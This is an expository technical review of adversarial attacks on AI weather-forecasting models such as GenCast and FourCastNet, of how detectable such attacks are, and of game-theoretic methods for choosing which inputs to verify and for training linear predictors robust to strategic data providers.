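The last two columns describe different attacks. The low detection rates are for perturbations just large enough to produce an extreme forecast, not for those that added 30.7 m/s of wind. Larger perturbations are easier to detect. An older attack method needed more noise to produce the same extremes, and the same test detected it in 46% of cases for temperature and over 95% for wind and rain.

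Imgrund and colleagues also tried to hide three real events. They removed the heavy rain of Cyclone Amphan (2020) from the forecast for the target region and the extreme temperatures from the forecast for the 2006 European heat wave. For Hurricane Katrina (2005), they lowered the forecast wind near New Orleans and raised it at a second location, and the predicted track moved toward that location. These single cases show that such changes are possible, but not how often they would succeed.

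### What "0.25%" means

The paper's abstract describes the attack as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements. In the experiments, however, the attacker could change every grid point, and the percentages limited how much noise was added, not how many values were altered.

The perturbation was also probably larger than 0.25% of the background error. The paper calls the figure an "increase in noise", and the variances of independent noise sources add. If the background error has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the perturbation has standard deviation $\epsilon$, the total standard deviation is $\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon^2}$. For this to exceed $\sigma$ by 0.25%, $\epsilon$ has to be about $0.07\sigma$, or about 28 times $0.0025\sigma$.

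A later replication supports this reading. In *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026) reran the attack with a cap of 0.07 in normalised units, and they say they followed the original implementation.

A perturbation of this size is still small compared with the ordinary uncertainty about the weather. But the cap applies to the standard deviation over the whole globe, so an attacker can concentrate the changes in a few places. An attacker who alters only 1% of the grid points can make the changes there ten times as large, or about 0.7 background standard deviations. A forecaster would learn much more from a map of the changes than from the global figure.

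### As high as possible, or a chosen value?

Most of these attacks on GenCast tried to make the forecast temperature, wind or rain at a place as high or as low as possible, rather than move it toward a chosen value as an attractive attack would. In the heat wave test, the attack was meant to hide the heat but overshot, producing a summer forecast of 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea, which any forecaster would question. Imgrund and colleagues note that an attacker could avoid this by specifying a desired temperature.

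The results suggest that an attacker could pull a single forecast value to a chosen target. Suppose the attacker wants to raise the forecast temperature at one place by 10 °C and has a perturbation that raises it by 24 °C. If the perturbation is gradually scaled down to zero, with the model's random draws held fixed, the forecast moves continuously back to its unperturbed value, so at some scale the increase is exactly 10 °C. In practice the attacker doesn't know the random draws, so the increase would only be close to 10 °C. This argument does not extend to a whole weather map, where moving one value to its target may move others away from theirs.

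Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025), in *FABLE*, tested attacks that pull a forecast toward a chosen target. For temperature, the targets were 9 to 10 °C above or below the forecast from unaltered inputs at chosen places. They attacked two neural networks, CLCRN with US data and a version of Nvidia's FourCastNet adapted to a coarse global grid. FABLE, their own method, favours fine-grained changes to the input, while ALA and the PGD attack are existing methods they adapted. The errors below are totals in standardised units.

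| Search | US data: error at the target | US data: error elsewhere | Global data: error at the target | Global data: error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FABLE | 0.37 | 1.3 | 3.05 | 21.6 |
| ALA | 0.36 | 2.4 | 0.63 | 14.5 |
| PGD | 0.41 | 9.7 | 0.69 | 36.6 |
| Best of several random perturbations | 2.22 | 288 | 37.62 | 6,237 |

The gradient searches came much closer to the target than random noise did and disturbed the rest of the map far less. On the global data, FABLE changed the inputs less than half as much as ALA but left almost five times as much error at the target. FABLE also disturbed the rest of the map more, although Deng and colleagues write that its error there is consistently smaller.

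In preliminary tests of existing methods, a looser cap on the input changes brought the forecast closer to the target but increased the error elsewhere. The paper does not give the error at the target before the attack, so readers can't calculate what share of the initial distance each search removed.

*Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a more ambitious target, an entire weather map. The researchers tried to make FourCastNet's 24-hour forecast look like the weather at 120 hours. With no limits on the attack, the forecast temperatures were closer to the target map than to the true one. The result was similar when the attacker could change only temperatures near the surface. When the attacker could change only a patch over South America, the forecast there changed but did not match the target. The researchers suspect that the model mixes nearby regions and so dilutes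 local changes.

They describe their perturbations as smaller than random noise that barely affects the model, but this comparison is misleading. It spreads the noise over all 20 weather variables, while the attack on temperature puts everything into one. The temperature attack is 0.565 times the size of noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, so the typical change to temperature is

$$0.565 \times 0.3 \times \sqrt{20} \approx 0.76$$

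standard deviations, assuming that each variable is scaled to a standard deviation of 1. With the global temperature data used by Deng and colleagues, that would be about 16 °C. The test shows that FourCastNet can be steered toward a chosen map, but not that small changes are enough.

*Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (2025) altered weather forecasts so that a separate cyclone-detection system reported storm tracks chosen by the attacker. Its method did so more reliably, and with fewer false alarms, than conventional attacks. The main attack changes the forecast itself, so it requires a different kind of access than falsifying observations does.

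### Full access to the model and the grid

The GenCast attack requires the model's weights. Imgrund and colleagues consider this realistic because developers have published many leading weather models. They estimate that an attacker who could only test inputs on a live system that produces one forecast every 12 hours would need about 500 days for 1,000 attempts.

An attacker without access to a model's weights might prepare the attack on a similar public model. Ueyama and colleagues tested this kind of transfer by applying perturbations computed for GenCast to GraphCast, another Google DeepMind model. In their examples, the perturbations reduced the forecast rain in India and Brazil but not sufficiently in Japan. Keeping the weights secret would therefore make an attack less reliable but would not rule it out.

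A bigger limitation is that the attack changes the finished grid. An attacker with a satellite can change only that satellite's measurements, which data assimilation then combines with many other observations and a short-range forecast. If a small change $u$ to the measurements changes the grid by approximately $Ku$, it changes the weather model's output by approximately $JKu$, where $J$ is the model's Jacobian. Many grid perturbations may be impossible to produce this way. Imgrund and colleagues set a budget they consider conservative for one satellite, but a perturbation within that budget may still have a pattern that the satellite cannot create.

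The attacker might also have to repeat the attack, because forecasting centres issue new forecasts as new data arrive. A false forecast for Friday made on Wednesday could disappear on Thursday. But each new grid draws on the previous forecast, so an attacker with lasting access could spread smaller changes over several days. The study tested neither possibility.

Part of this obstacle may disappear. *From observations to forecasts* (2026), from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), describes the centre's AI-DOP model, which now makes real-time forecasts directly from observations, without computing a grid first. An attacker who had the weights of such a model could compute how each measurement affects the forecast. An assessor could use the same calculation to measure directly how far one satellite's data can move a forecast.

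### Can forecasters detect the changes?

The detection rates in the GenCast study come from a test of whether the grid's total variance is higher than expected. Imgrund and colleagues gave the defender perfect knowledge of the normal variance, which no real forecaster has, and concluded that statistical detection is not a viable defence. That conclusion is too broad to draw from one test, because this test ignores where the changes are and how they relate to each other, and so cannot use the structure that distinguishes an attack from random noise.

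The replication found such a structure. Ueyama and colleagues attacked all 219 cases of extreme rain in their 2022 data, this time to reduce the rain, and removed 95% of it from the forecasts for the target areas. The changes were largest in the upper atmosphere, although this kind of rain forms mainly lower down. In some cases the rain vanished from the forecast without increasing nearby.

But a defender can't rely on attacks looking unphysical. Ueyama and colleagues, who are interested in weather control, developed another method that produces more plausible changes. At one setting, it still removed 80% of the forecast rain and brought every point in the target areas below the threshold for extreme rain.

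Deng and colleagues tested three standard anomaly detectors on the attacks against FourCastNet. An *isolation forest*, which looks for inputs that are easy to separate from the rest, flagged 95% of FABLE's attacks, but only 65% of the inputs it flagged were attacks. If the test contained equal numbers of attacked and unaltered inputs, the detector also flagged about half of the unaltered ones. The other two detectors missed 47% and 93% of FABLE's attacks.

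Forecasters can also compare the AI forecast with one from a physics-based model. Imgrund and colleagues point out that checking only when the AI model predicts an extreme would miss an attack that hides one. They also consider disagreement between the forecasts weak evidence of an attack, since AI models sometimes predict real extremes earlier. They expect training on attacked inputs to be too expensive or to reduce accuracy. They recommend testing robustness during development and, for critical uses, relying only on trusted data sources.

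### AI models in official forecasts

Official forecasting centres now routinely use AI models alongside physics-based ones. The US agency NOAA put its global AI model, AIGFS, into operation in December 2025, according to *AI 기상예측 모델, 슈퍼컴퓨터 예보를 넘어섰나* (Lee, 2026), a Korean review of the evidence. AIGFS produces a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes and uses 0.3% of the computing resources of NOAA's physics-based model. ECMWF made its AI model, AIFS, operational in 2025. It launched an ensemble version the same year, according to its newsletter, cited in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026).

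Use of AI forecasting models is still spreading. In November 2026, ECMWF's *Forecast-in-a-Box* (2026) announced a pilot of software that lets public institutions run AI forecasts on their own machines. In December, ECMWF added experimental forecasts up to six weeks ahead (*AIFS-SUBS*, 2026). If many institutions run the same model on the same starting data, one false input could affect all of their forecasts.

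The physics-based models remain useful as a check on AI models, but the two also disagree without any attack. Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS-TC*, note that AI models predict tropical cyclone tracks better but greatly underestimate the storms' intensity. Lee describes a 2026 study in which ECMWF's physics-based model beat three AI models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. Disagreement between the forecasts is therefore hardest to interpret in extreme weather, when a false forecast could do the most harm.

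None of the attacks described here targeted AIFS or AIGFS, and results from GenCast or FourCastNet may not apply to them. *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (2026) added random noise to the starting data of six models, with a standard deviation as large as the data's own. Aurora and SFNO largely removed the noise and then produced realistic weather, but the noise severely disturbed the forecasts of AIFS and GraphCast. Because the noise was random and so large, the test doesn't show how AIFS would respond to a small, carefully chosen change.

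## Choosing what to inspect when the attacker's target is unknown

Imgrund and colleagues recommend trusted data sources for critical forecasts. But verifying data costs money, and a forecaster may be able to check only one or two inputs. Alfeld and colleagues (2017) show how to choose which inputs to check without knowing the attacker's target. One example is an insurance company that predicts an applicant's future costs and can verify parts of the application with third parties.

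They treat the problem as a *Stackelberg game*, in which one side commits to a choice and the other side responds:

1. The forecaster picks an action $b$, such as verifying Tuesday's figure, and publishes it.
2. The attacker sees the predictor, the action and the honest input $x$.
3. The attacker picks a perturbation $\delta$ from $A_b$, the set of perturbations that are still possible under that action.
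4. The forecaster receives $x + \delta$ and suffers a loss equal to the distance between $f(x+\delta)$ and the honest prediction $f(x)$.

The forecaster never learns how large this loss was, because that would require knowing $x$. The forecaster also doesn't know the attacker's target, loss or effort. The forecaster does know the attacker's limits, but the results below no longer hold if the real attacker has a larger budget than assumed.

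### The worst attractive attack is a repulsive attack

To compare two actions, the forecaster seems to need the best attack for every possible target, loss and effort. The first theorem in the 2017 paper replaces all of these with a single repulsive attack. For any input and any action,

$$\max_{t,\;\text{loss},\;\text{effort}} \lVert f(x+\delta^{*}) - f(x) \rVert \;=\; \max_{\delta \in A_b} \lVert f(x+\delta) - f(x) \rVert,$$

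where $\delta^{*}$ is the best attack for an attacker with that target, loss and effort.

The left side cannot be larger than the right, because $\delta^{*}$ is in $A_b$ whatever the attacker's target is, and the right side is the most damage any member of $A_b$ can do.

The left side cannot be smaller either, because one particular attacker does exactly as much damage as the repulsive attack $\delta^{\text{rep}}$. This attacker's target is $f(x+\delta^{\text{rep}})$, and it measures distance the same way as the forecaster and can change the inputs without effort. Since $\delta^{\text{rep}}$ hits the target exactly, no attack is better for this attacker. Any other equally good perturbation must produce the same output, so it does the same damage.

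Alfeld and colleagues call this imagined attacker a phantom. The forecaster computes the phantom's attack under each action and picks the action that limits the damage most.

The theorem holds for any predictor, including a neural network, but it doesn't show how to find the repulsive attack. If a gradient search falls further short of the worst attack under one action than under another, the forecaster may choose the wrong action.

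### Why repulsive attacks are hard to compute

Against a linear predictor, the repulsive attacker maximises the convex function $|M\delta|^2$, so a locally optimal attack may still be far from the best.

The One Week forecaster has such a trap. Suppose the attacker can change each day's value by at most 1. Raising both days by 1 gives a squared shift of 0.503, and any small permitted adjustment to those changes reduces it. But raising Monday by 1 and lowering Tuesday by 1 gives 1.682, more than three times as much.

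Every perturbation within the caps is a weighted average of the corners of the feasible set, where each change is at its upper or lower cap. A convex function therefore reaches its maximum at a corner, so the forecaster only has to check the corners. With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ corners, but only half need checking because the other half are their mirror images. That leaves 16 for an AR model of order 5, which a computer checks instantly, but 537 million for order 30.

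Hendrickx and Olshevsky (2009), in *Matrix P-norms are NP-hard to approximate if p ≠ 1,2,∞*, prove that no method can find the worst attack quickly in every large case unless P = NP. Any network of points joined by lines defines a predictor with one input per point and one output per line, equal to the difference between the inputs at the line's two ends. If each input can change by at most 1, some worst attack changes every input by exactly 1 or −1. An output then shifts by 2 if the changes at its line's two ends have opposite signs, and otherwise stays the same. The total squared shift is therefore four times the number of lines between the points marked 1 and the points marked −1. Finding the worst attack means dividing the points into two groups with as many lines as possible between them, an NP-hard problem called maximum cut. For a triangle, the best division cuts two of the three lines,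 so the largest total squared shift is 8.

Their proof also covers approximations. For this kind of cap and Euclidean distance, even getting within 0.7% of the largest shift is NP-hard.

Objois and Vladu (2025), in *Approximating q → p Norms of Non-Negative Matrices in Nearly-Linear Time*, show that the problem is much easier when the predictor's matrix has no negative entries. With a cap on each input, the worst attack on such a predictor raises every input by the full cap. This easier case includes every AR model whose weights are all zero or positive. It also includes any matrix whose negative entries can be removed by reversing the signs of whole rows or columns.

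For other predictors with many inputs, the forecaster can compute an upper bound. If each of $n$ changes is at most $\beta$, the Euclidean length of the perturbation is at most $\beta\sqrt{n}$, and the worst attack under a cap on length is easy to compute. In the One Week example, with each day's change capped at 1, this gives a bound of 1.691, just above the true maximum of 1.682.

### Why a cap on length makes them easy

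Alfeld and colleagues therefore limit the attacker to

$$|G\delta| \le c,$$

where $c$ is the budget and the matrix $G$ sets how much of it each change uses up. If $G$ has 1 and 2 on its diagonal, a change to the second input uses twice as much as the same change to the first. The permitted perturbations form an ellipsoid, or a sphere if $G$ is the identity matrix. The forecaster's loss is $\delta^{\top}M^{\top}WM\delta$, with $W = V^{\top}V$ setting the importance of each output.

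Let $u = G\delta/c$. The limit becomes $|u| \le 1$, and since $\delta = cG^{-1}u$, the loss becomes

$$|VM\delta|^2 = c^2\,|VMG^{-1}u|^2.$$

A matrix can stretch a vector of length 1 by at most its largest singular value, $s_1$. The worst loss is therefore $c^2s_1^2$, and the attack that causes it is $\delta^{\text{rep}} = cG^{-1}u_1$, where $u_1$ is the input direction that belongs to $s_1$. For a large matrix, the forecaster can find $u_1$ with the *power method*, which repeatedly multiplies a starting vector by $(VMG^{-1})^{\top}VMG^{-1}$ and rescales the result.

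Verifying input $i$ forces $\delta_i = 0$, which Alfeld and colleagues represent by setting row $i$ and column $i$ of $G^{-1}$ to zero. This shortcut is correct when $G$ is diagonal, as in all their experiments, but can be wrong when the limit links changes on different days. Suppose the limit is $\delta_1^2 + \delta_1\delta_2 + \delta_2^2 \le 1$ and the forecaster verifies the first day. The attacker can then change the second day by at most 1, but the shortcut with a symmetric $G$ gives a maximum of 1.12. It is safer to delete the input's column from $M$ and its row and column from $G^{\top}G$, and then compute a new $G$.

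### Two stock prices

The running example in the 2017 paper is a forecaster who uses Wednesday's and Thursday's stock prices to predict Friday's and Saturday's. The AR model puts a weight of 1.5 on the latest price and −1 on the one before, which gives

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1.5 \\ -1.5 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Let the attacker's changes have a Euclidean length of at most 1, and let both forecasts matter equally. The worst squared shift is then the largest eigenvalue of

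$$M^{\top}M = \begin{pmatrix} 3.25 & -3.375 \\ -3.375 & 3.8125 \end{pmatrix},$$

which is 6.92. The power method finds it quickly. Starting from a change to Wednesday alone, two multiplications are enough to get 6.92.

If the forecaster verifies one day, the attacker can only use the other, and the worst squared shift is the squared length of that day's column in $M$:

| Verified day | Worst change to (Wednesday, Thursday) | Shift in (Friday, Saturday) | Squared shift |
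|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.68, −0.74) | (−1.78, −1.94) | 6.92 |
| Wednesday | (0, 1) | (1.5, 1.25) | 3.81 |
| Thursday | (1, 0) | (−1, −1.5) | 3.25 |

The forecaster should verify Thursday's price, which reduces the worst loss by 53%, compared with 45% for Wednesday's. Either check helps a lot because the worst attack depends on changing both prices. Raising Wednesday's price and lowering Thursday's each push both forecasts down.

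Alfeld and colleagues consider only fixed actions, which the attacker sees in advance. A forecaster who can keep the choice secret until the attacker has acted could do better by choosing at random. If the forecaster verifies Wednesday with probability 0.46 and Thursday with probability 0.54, the expected squared shift is at most

$$0.46 \times 3.81\,\delta_{\text{Thu}}^2 + 0.54 \times 3.25\,\delta_{\text{Wed}}^2 \approx 1.75\,(\delta_{\text{Thu}}^2 + \delta_{\text{Wed}}^2) \le 1.75.$$

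This is little more than half the loss of 3.25 that remains when the forecaster always verifies Thursday. To achieve it, the forecaster has to keep one decision secret but can still publish the probabilities. Alfeld and colleagues deliberately avoid relying on such secrecy.

### Ten futures markets

Alfeld and colleagues tested the method on futures prices for ten markets, including gold, natural gas, rough rice, the Russian ruble and the Nasdaq 100. For each market they fitted an AR model of order 5 to about a month of daily prices and forecast seven days ahead. The attacker's changes had a Euclidean length of at most 1, and the forecaster could verify one of the five daily prices used as input to the forecast.

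Alfeld and colleagues report that the best choice reduced the worst-case loss by between 78% (the ruble) and more than 97% (silver). These percentages don't depend on the attacker's budget, because the loss grows with $c^2$ whether or not the forecaster verifies a day. The loss measures squared shifts, so the shifts themselves shrink by less, about 53% for the ruble and 83% for silver.

In all ten markets, the best day to verify was the last one, which also had the largest weight. This is probably because prices usually change little from one day to the next, so the models relied mostly on the latest price. If a model used only the latest price, verifying that price would remove the whole threat. A single check would probably help less for series that depend more evenly on several past values.

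The test also assumes that the attacker falsifies records, because verification does not stop someone who moves the market itself by trading.

### Can a simple rule replace the calculation?

The ten markets suggest verifying either the day with the largest weight or the last day. To test these two rules, Alfeld and colleagues drew 10,000 random stationary models of order 5 and computed the best day to verify for each. The day with the largest weight was best for about 55% of the models, and the last day was best for about 49%. Neither day was best for about 24%.

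The two rules picked the same day for about 31% of the models, and that day was the best choice about 94% of the time. When the rules disagree, the day with the largest weight is best in about 38% of cases and the last day in about 29%. Alfeld and colleagues do not report how much extra damage a wrong choice allows, so a rule that is often wrong might still be nearly as good as the calculation. But the calculation takes only five singular value decompositions for a model of order 5, so there is little reason to use a rule.

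They also mapped the best choice for models of order 2, with both weights between −3 and 3, and found a curved boundary that they compare to a bat's wings. For forecasts two days ahead, the boundary has a simple formula. Let $a_1$ be the weight on the latest value and $a_2$ the weight on the one before. The columns of $M$ are $(a_2,\; a_1a_2)$ for the earlier day and $(a_1,\; a_1^2 + a_2)$ for the later one. Comparing their squared lengths shows that, as long as $a_1$ is not zero, the forecaster should verify the later day if

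$$a_1^2 > (a_2 - 1)^2 - 2.$$

In the stock example, Thursday is the better choice, but only narrowly, since 2.25 is more than 2. The One Week weights give 0.25 on the left and 0.56 on the right, so a forecaster who only predicts Wednesday and Thursday should verify Monday. If the forecaster also predicts Friday, Tuesday is the better choice, because Friday's forecast depends much more on Tuesday than on Monday. Verifying Monday then leaves a worst squared shift of 0.598, compared with 0.494 for Tuesday. The largest-weight rule gives Monday in both cases because it doesn't depend on how far ahead the forecaster predicts.

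### Other limits and two swapped formulas

The largest shift per unit of budget is the *induced norm* of $M$. It depends on how the attacker's changes count toward the budget and how the forecaster measures the shift. Lewis (2023), in *A top nine list*, proves the formulas for nine combinations. With a budget of 1, $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs, they are:

| Limit on the attacker | Sum of absolute shifts | Euclidean length of the shift | Largest single shift |
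|---|---|---|---|
| Total absolute change | Largest column sum | Longest column | Largest entry |
| Euclidean length | Check $2^m$ sign patterns | Largest singular value | Longest row |
| Cap on each change | Check $2^n$ corners | Check $2^n$ corners | Largest row sum |

Column and row sums are sums of absolute values. The three combinations that need exponentially many checks are NP-hard, and the other six can be computed quickly. *The Generalized Matrix Norm Problem* (2023) notes that the general problem is hard for most choices of limit and loss, although some cases can be approximated within a constant factor.

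With a total budget, the worst attack uses all of it on one input, so the forecaster only has to compare the columns of $M$. When the forecaster cares about the largest shift in any single output, comparing the rows is enough, because each output can be treated separately.

Alfeld and colleagues mention two of these formulas as extensions of their method, but swap them. The correct formula for the 1-norm, which applies to a total budget and the sum of absolute shifts, is the largest column sum. For the infinity-norm, which applies to a cap on each change and the largest shift, it is the largest row sum.

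In the One Week example, the largest column sum is 1.325 (Tuesday) and the largest row sum is 1.1 (Wednesday's forecast). An attacker with a total budget of 1 can therefore shift the three forecasts by a combined 1.325, but the swapped formula gives only 1.1. The mistake makes no difference in the stock example, where both sums are 2.75, or in the experiments, which all use Euclidean lengths.

The best day to verify can also depend on the combination of the attacker's limit and the forecaster's measure of harm. If the One Week attacker has a total budget and the forecaster cares about the sum of shifts, Tuesday is better, since it leaves 1.11 instead of 1.325. If the attacker has a cap on each day and the forecaster cares about the largest shift, Monday is better, since it leaves 0.5 instead of 0.6.

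An action can also be a choice between several trained models. The forecaster computes the worst attack on each and compares the results, but also has to consider accuracy, because a model that ignores its inputs is immune to these attacks but useless for forecasting. Simplifying a model does not necessarily make it safer. Choi and Alfeld show in *Theoretical Bounds on the Adversarial Robustness of Reduced-Rank Regression* that, for linear models with several outputs, requiring the weight matrix to have a low rank doesn't affect robustness when the model minimises mean squared error and the Euclidean length of the attacker's change is capped.

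### When the forecaster knows the attacker's aim

The phantom may want a forecast that nobody would profit from. In the One Week example with a Euclidean cap of 1, the worst attack raises Wednesday's forecast by 0.77 and lowers Friday's by 0.50, or does the opposite. If real attackers want something else, preparing for the phantom can lead the forecaster to verify the wrong day.

The running target shows how. Suppose the attacker wants (1, 0, 0), has the same cap and minimises squared loss without an effort term. The results are:

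| Verified day | Worst squared shift, any target | Squared shift by this attacker | This attacker's remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.845 | 0.247 | 0.865 |
| Monday | 0.598 | 0.270 | 1.638 |
| Tuesday | 0.494 | 0.494 | 1.393 |

A forecaster who plans for the worst target verifies Tuesday. Verifying Monday is better against this attacker, because the forecast moves less and ends up further from the attacker's target.

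Verifying either day makes the attack less successful but more harmful to the forecaster, because the forecast moves further from the honest one than if neither day were verified. With both days available, the attacker can put most of the shift on Thursday, where the honest forecast is furthest from the target. With only Monday available, the attacker has to accept larger side effects on the other days. The theorem allows this because it only concerns the worst attacker.

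What to verify therefore depends on the forecaster's goal. If the goal is to make an attack unprofitable, the last column of the table is the relevant one. If it is to keep the forecast close to the honest one against this attacker, the relevant column is the one before it, and the best choice is to verify nothing.

The conflict disappears if the predictor has only one output and the Euclidean length of the attacker's change to the inputs is capped. Every attacker wants to move the same number up or down, and verifying the input with the largest weight leaves the least room to do so, whatever the target. With several outputs, different attackers can favour different inputs.

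*Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation* (2025), which studies attacks on sensor networks, argues that if performance is acceptable in the worst case, it will always be acceptable. This is a good reason to plan for the worst case and to stop adding checks once it is tolerable. But if the worst case is still intolerable after every check the defender can make, the argument doesn't show where another check would help most.

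The forecaster may also be wrong about the attacker's target. In the example, a forecaster who verifies Monday because they are mistaken about the target faces a worst squared shift of 0.598 instead of 0.494, an increase of 21%. A forecaster who verifies Tuesday although the target really is (1, 0, 0) faces a shift of 0.494 instead of 0.270, an increase of 83%. Ignoring good information therefore increases the shift by a larger percentage here than trusting bad information does, but the opposite can be true in other models.

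In *SHERLOC*, Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026) observe that many defences assume a predefined threat model, and they aim instead to learn an opponent's characteristics by evaluating statistical hypotheses. Even without such a method, a forecaster often knows something about who might attack. A gas seller, for instance, has more reason to fear forecasts that are too low than too high.

Such a forecaster can list the plausible targets and compute the exact attractive attack toward each one for every possible check. For a linear predictor with five inputs and 100 targets, this means solving only 500 small convex problems. The forecaster can then rule out checks whose worst-case damage over all targets is intolerable and choose the one with the lowest average damage from the rest. In the One Week example, if the largest tolerable squared shift is 0.6, both days qualify, and the forecaster picks the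 one with the lower average damage over the listed targets. If the limit is 0.5, only Tuesday qualifies.

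## Training a linear predictor that expects to be attacked

A forecaster who cannot verify every input can also choose the predictor's weights so that its predictions are accurate after an attacker has changed the inputs. The usual model for this is the *Stackelberg prediction game*, which Brückner and Scheffer introduced in 2011. In this game, the forecaster is the *learner* and the attackers are *data providers*.

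In *Optimal Learning from Verified Training Data*, Bishop, Tran-Thanh and Gerding (2020) point out that data often come from self-interested people who are less malicious than the attackers in most security research. For example, a health insurance applicant may change a few answers to get a lower premium, without caring how well the insurer predicts anyone else's costs.

### The game with squared loss

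The learner first publishes the weights $w$ of a linear predictor with one output. Provider $i$ has an honest input $x_i$ with true value $y_i$, and wants the prediction to be $t_i$ (papers on this game write $z_i$). Each provider then makes the best attractive attack, where effort is $\lambda$ times the sum of squared changes to $x_i$. The learner wants the predictions after these attacks to be as close as possible to the true values.

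The learner chooses $w$ by simulating the attacks on examples whose honest inputs, true values and targets are known. The providers alter the inputs in response to weights that are already fixed, so this is an attack on test inputs, although some papers describe the altered inputs as training data.

Two-level problems like this one are NP-hard in general, but here the attacker's single-output formula replaces the inner problem with a weighted average of the honest prediction and the target. The learner's error becomes

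$$E(w) = \sum_i \left( \frac{w^{\top}x_i + a\,t_i}{1+a} - y_i \right)^2, \qquad a = \frac{|w|^2}{\lambda}.$$

### An example with one feature

Suppose there is one provider, with input 1, true value 1 and target 2, and let $\lambda = 1$. The attacked prediction is

$$\frac{w + 2w^2}{1+w^2}.$$

A learner who ignores the attack picks $w = 1$, which is right for the honest input. The provider then reports 1.5 instead of 1, so the prediction is 1.5. To predict 1 under attack, the learner has to solve $w^2 + w - 1 = 0$, whose positive solution is $w = 0.618$. The provider now reports 1.618, and the prediction is $0.618 \times 1.618 = 1$.

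The lower weight helps by lowering the honest prediction. The provider also closes only 28% of the gap, down from 50%, even though the provider changes the input more, by 0.618 instead of 0.5.

However, an honest provider now gets a prediction of 0.618 instead of 1. If a share $q$ of providers attack, the expected squared error is $0.25q$ for the ordinary weight, $w = 1$, and $0.146(1-q)$ for $w = 0.618$, so the ordinary weight is better when fewer than 37% attack. A weight in between can have a lower error than either. If half of the providers attack, the expected squared error is 0.051 for $w = 0.74$, compared with 0.125 for $w = 1$ and 0.073 for $w = 0.618$.

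Tong and colleagues include such a share in their version of the game, but the formula for $E(w)$ assumes that everyone attacks. Setting a provider's target to the true value does not make that provider honest, because they would still change the input to make the prediction more accurate.

### Why the problem is not convex

The equation $w^2 + w - 1 = 0$ has a second solution, $w = -1.618$. With this weight the provider reports −0.618, and the prediction is again exactly 1, so the squared error is 0 at both solutions. Halfway between them, at $w = -0.5$, the attacked prediction is 0 and the squared error is 1. $E(w)$ is therefore not convex and may have poor local minima.

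$E(w)$ counts only attacked predictions, so both solutions score as perfect even though the second, $w = -1.618$, makes a useless prediction of −1.618 for an honest provider. A learner who expects some honest providers should therefore also test the chosen weights on unaltered data.

### From thirty hard problems to one

Bishop and colleagues found a way to compute the global minimum despite this. Their method guesses a value $c$ for the lowest possible error, checks whether the learner can do better than $c$, and halves the remaining interval after each answer. Multiplying out the fraction in $E(w)$ turns each check into a question about a quadratic function: can

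$$\sum_i \big(w^{\top}x_i + a\,t_i - (1+a)\,y_i\big)^2 - c\,(1+a)^2$$

be negative when $|w|^2 = \lambda a$?

This problem is still not convex, but the *S-lemma* applies to quadratic functions constrained by a single quadratic equation. Under mild conditions, if the function is nonnegative wherever the equation holds, then adding some multiple of $|w|^2 - \lambda a$ makes it nonnegative everywhere. A quadratic function is nonnegative everywhere if its matrix has no negative eigenvalues, and *semidefinite programming* can search for a multiple that gives the matrix this property.

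In 2021, Wang and colleagues reported that this method solved about 30 semidefinite programs for each problem in their tests. They showed that one is enough if the solver finds $c$ and the multiple together. They then simplified that program into a *second-order cone program*, which replaces the condition on a large matrix with small separate conditions, roughly one for each feature. Setting it up requires computing the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a matrix with about as many rows as there are features.

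Wang and colleagues describe the cone program as more than 20,000 times faster than the original method, but that figure excludes the eigenvalue computation. In the case behind the figure, the cone program took 0.37 seconds and the eigenvalue computation took 0.41. With both included, the method is about 9,700 times faster, reducing the running time from about two hours to less than a second.

Another test measured accuracy on 1,599 red wines, with simulated producers who wanted higher quality scores for their weaker wines. The methods that find the global minimum had lower average errors under attack than ridge regression and an older method for the game. However, the simulated producers behaved exactly as the learner assumed, so the test gives little evidence of how the weights would perform against real producers.

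### Least squares on a sphere

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, found a simpler form by changing variables:

$$\tilde{w} = \frac{2w}{\sqrt{\lambda}\,(1+a)}, \qquad \tilde{a} = \frac{a-1}{a+1}.$$

These always satisfy $|\tilde{w}|^2 + \tilde{a}^2 = 1$, so each choice of weights corresponds to a point on a sphere of radius 1. The attacked prediction becomes linear in the new variables:

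$$\frac{w^{\top}x_i + a\,t_i}{1+a} = \frac{\sqrt{\lambda}}{2}\,\tilde{w}^{\top}x_i + \frac{1+\tilde{a}}{2}\,t_i.$$

The learner therefore solves an ordinary least squares problem, except that the solution must lie on the sphere. With one feature, the sphere is a circle. In the example above, the attacked prediction is $1 + \tilde{a} + \tilde{w}/2$, which equals 1 along a straight line through the circle's centre. The line cuts the circle at two points, which are the solutions $w = 0.618$ and $w = -1.618$.

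One point on the sphere, $\tilde{a} = 1$, has no matching weights. As the weights grow without limit, the solution approaches this point and the prediction for each provider approaches that provider's target. The method therefore assumes that some finite $w$ is best. This assumption can fail, for instance if every provider wants the true value and no linear predictor fits the honest data exactly.

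The sphere problem closely resembles an attack under a cap on Euclidean length, and similar solvers work for both. These solvers only need to multiply the data matrix by vectors, which is fast when most entries are zero. Here are some of the reported times in seconds. In the sparse problems, only 0.01% of the entries are nonzero.

| Examples × features | Bisection | One semidefinite program | Cone program | Sphere | Splitting | Source |
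|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 2,000, dense | 7,496 | 178 | 0.78 | – | – | Wang and colleagues, 2021 |
| 5,000 × 10,000, dense | – | – | 94.5 | 1.56 | – | Wang and colleagues, 2022 |
| 15,000 × 30,000, sparse | – | – | 991 | 0.037 | – | Wang and colleagues, 2022 |
| 15,000 × 30,000, sparse | – | – | 342 | 1.35 | 0.68 | Wei and colleagues, 2026 |

The cone program's times include the eigenvalue computation. On the real and synthetic data in the 2022 paper, the lowest errors found by the sphere solvers and the cone program differed by less than 0.005%. Any of these methods is fast enough for a forecaster with five or ten inputs.

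### The splitting method

The last solver in the table, from Wei and colleagues, keeps two copies of the solution. One copy minimises the squared error and ignores the sphere, the other stays on the sphere, and a penalty pulls the two together. Each round takes little computation because the learner factorises the main matrix only once.

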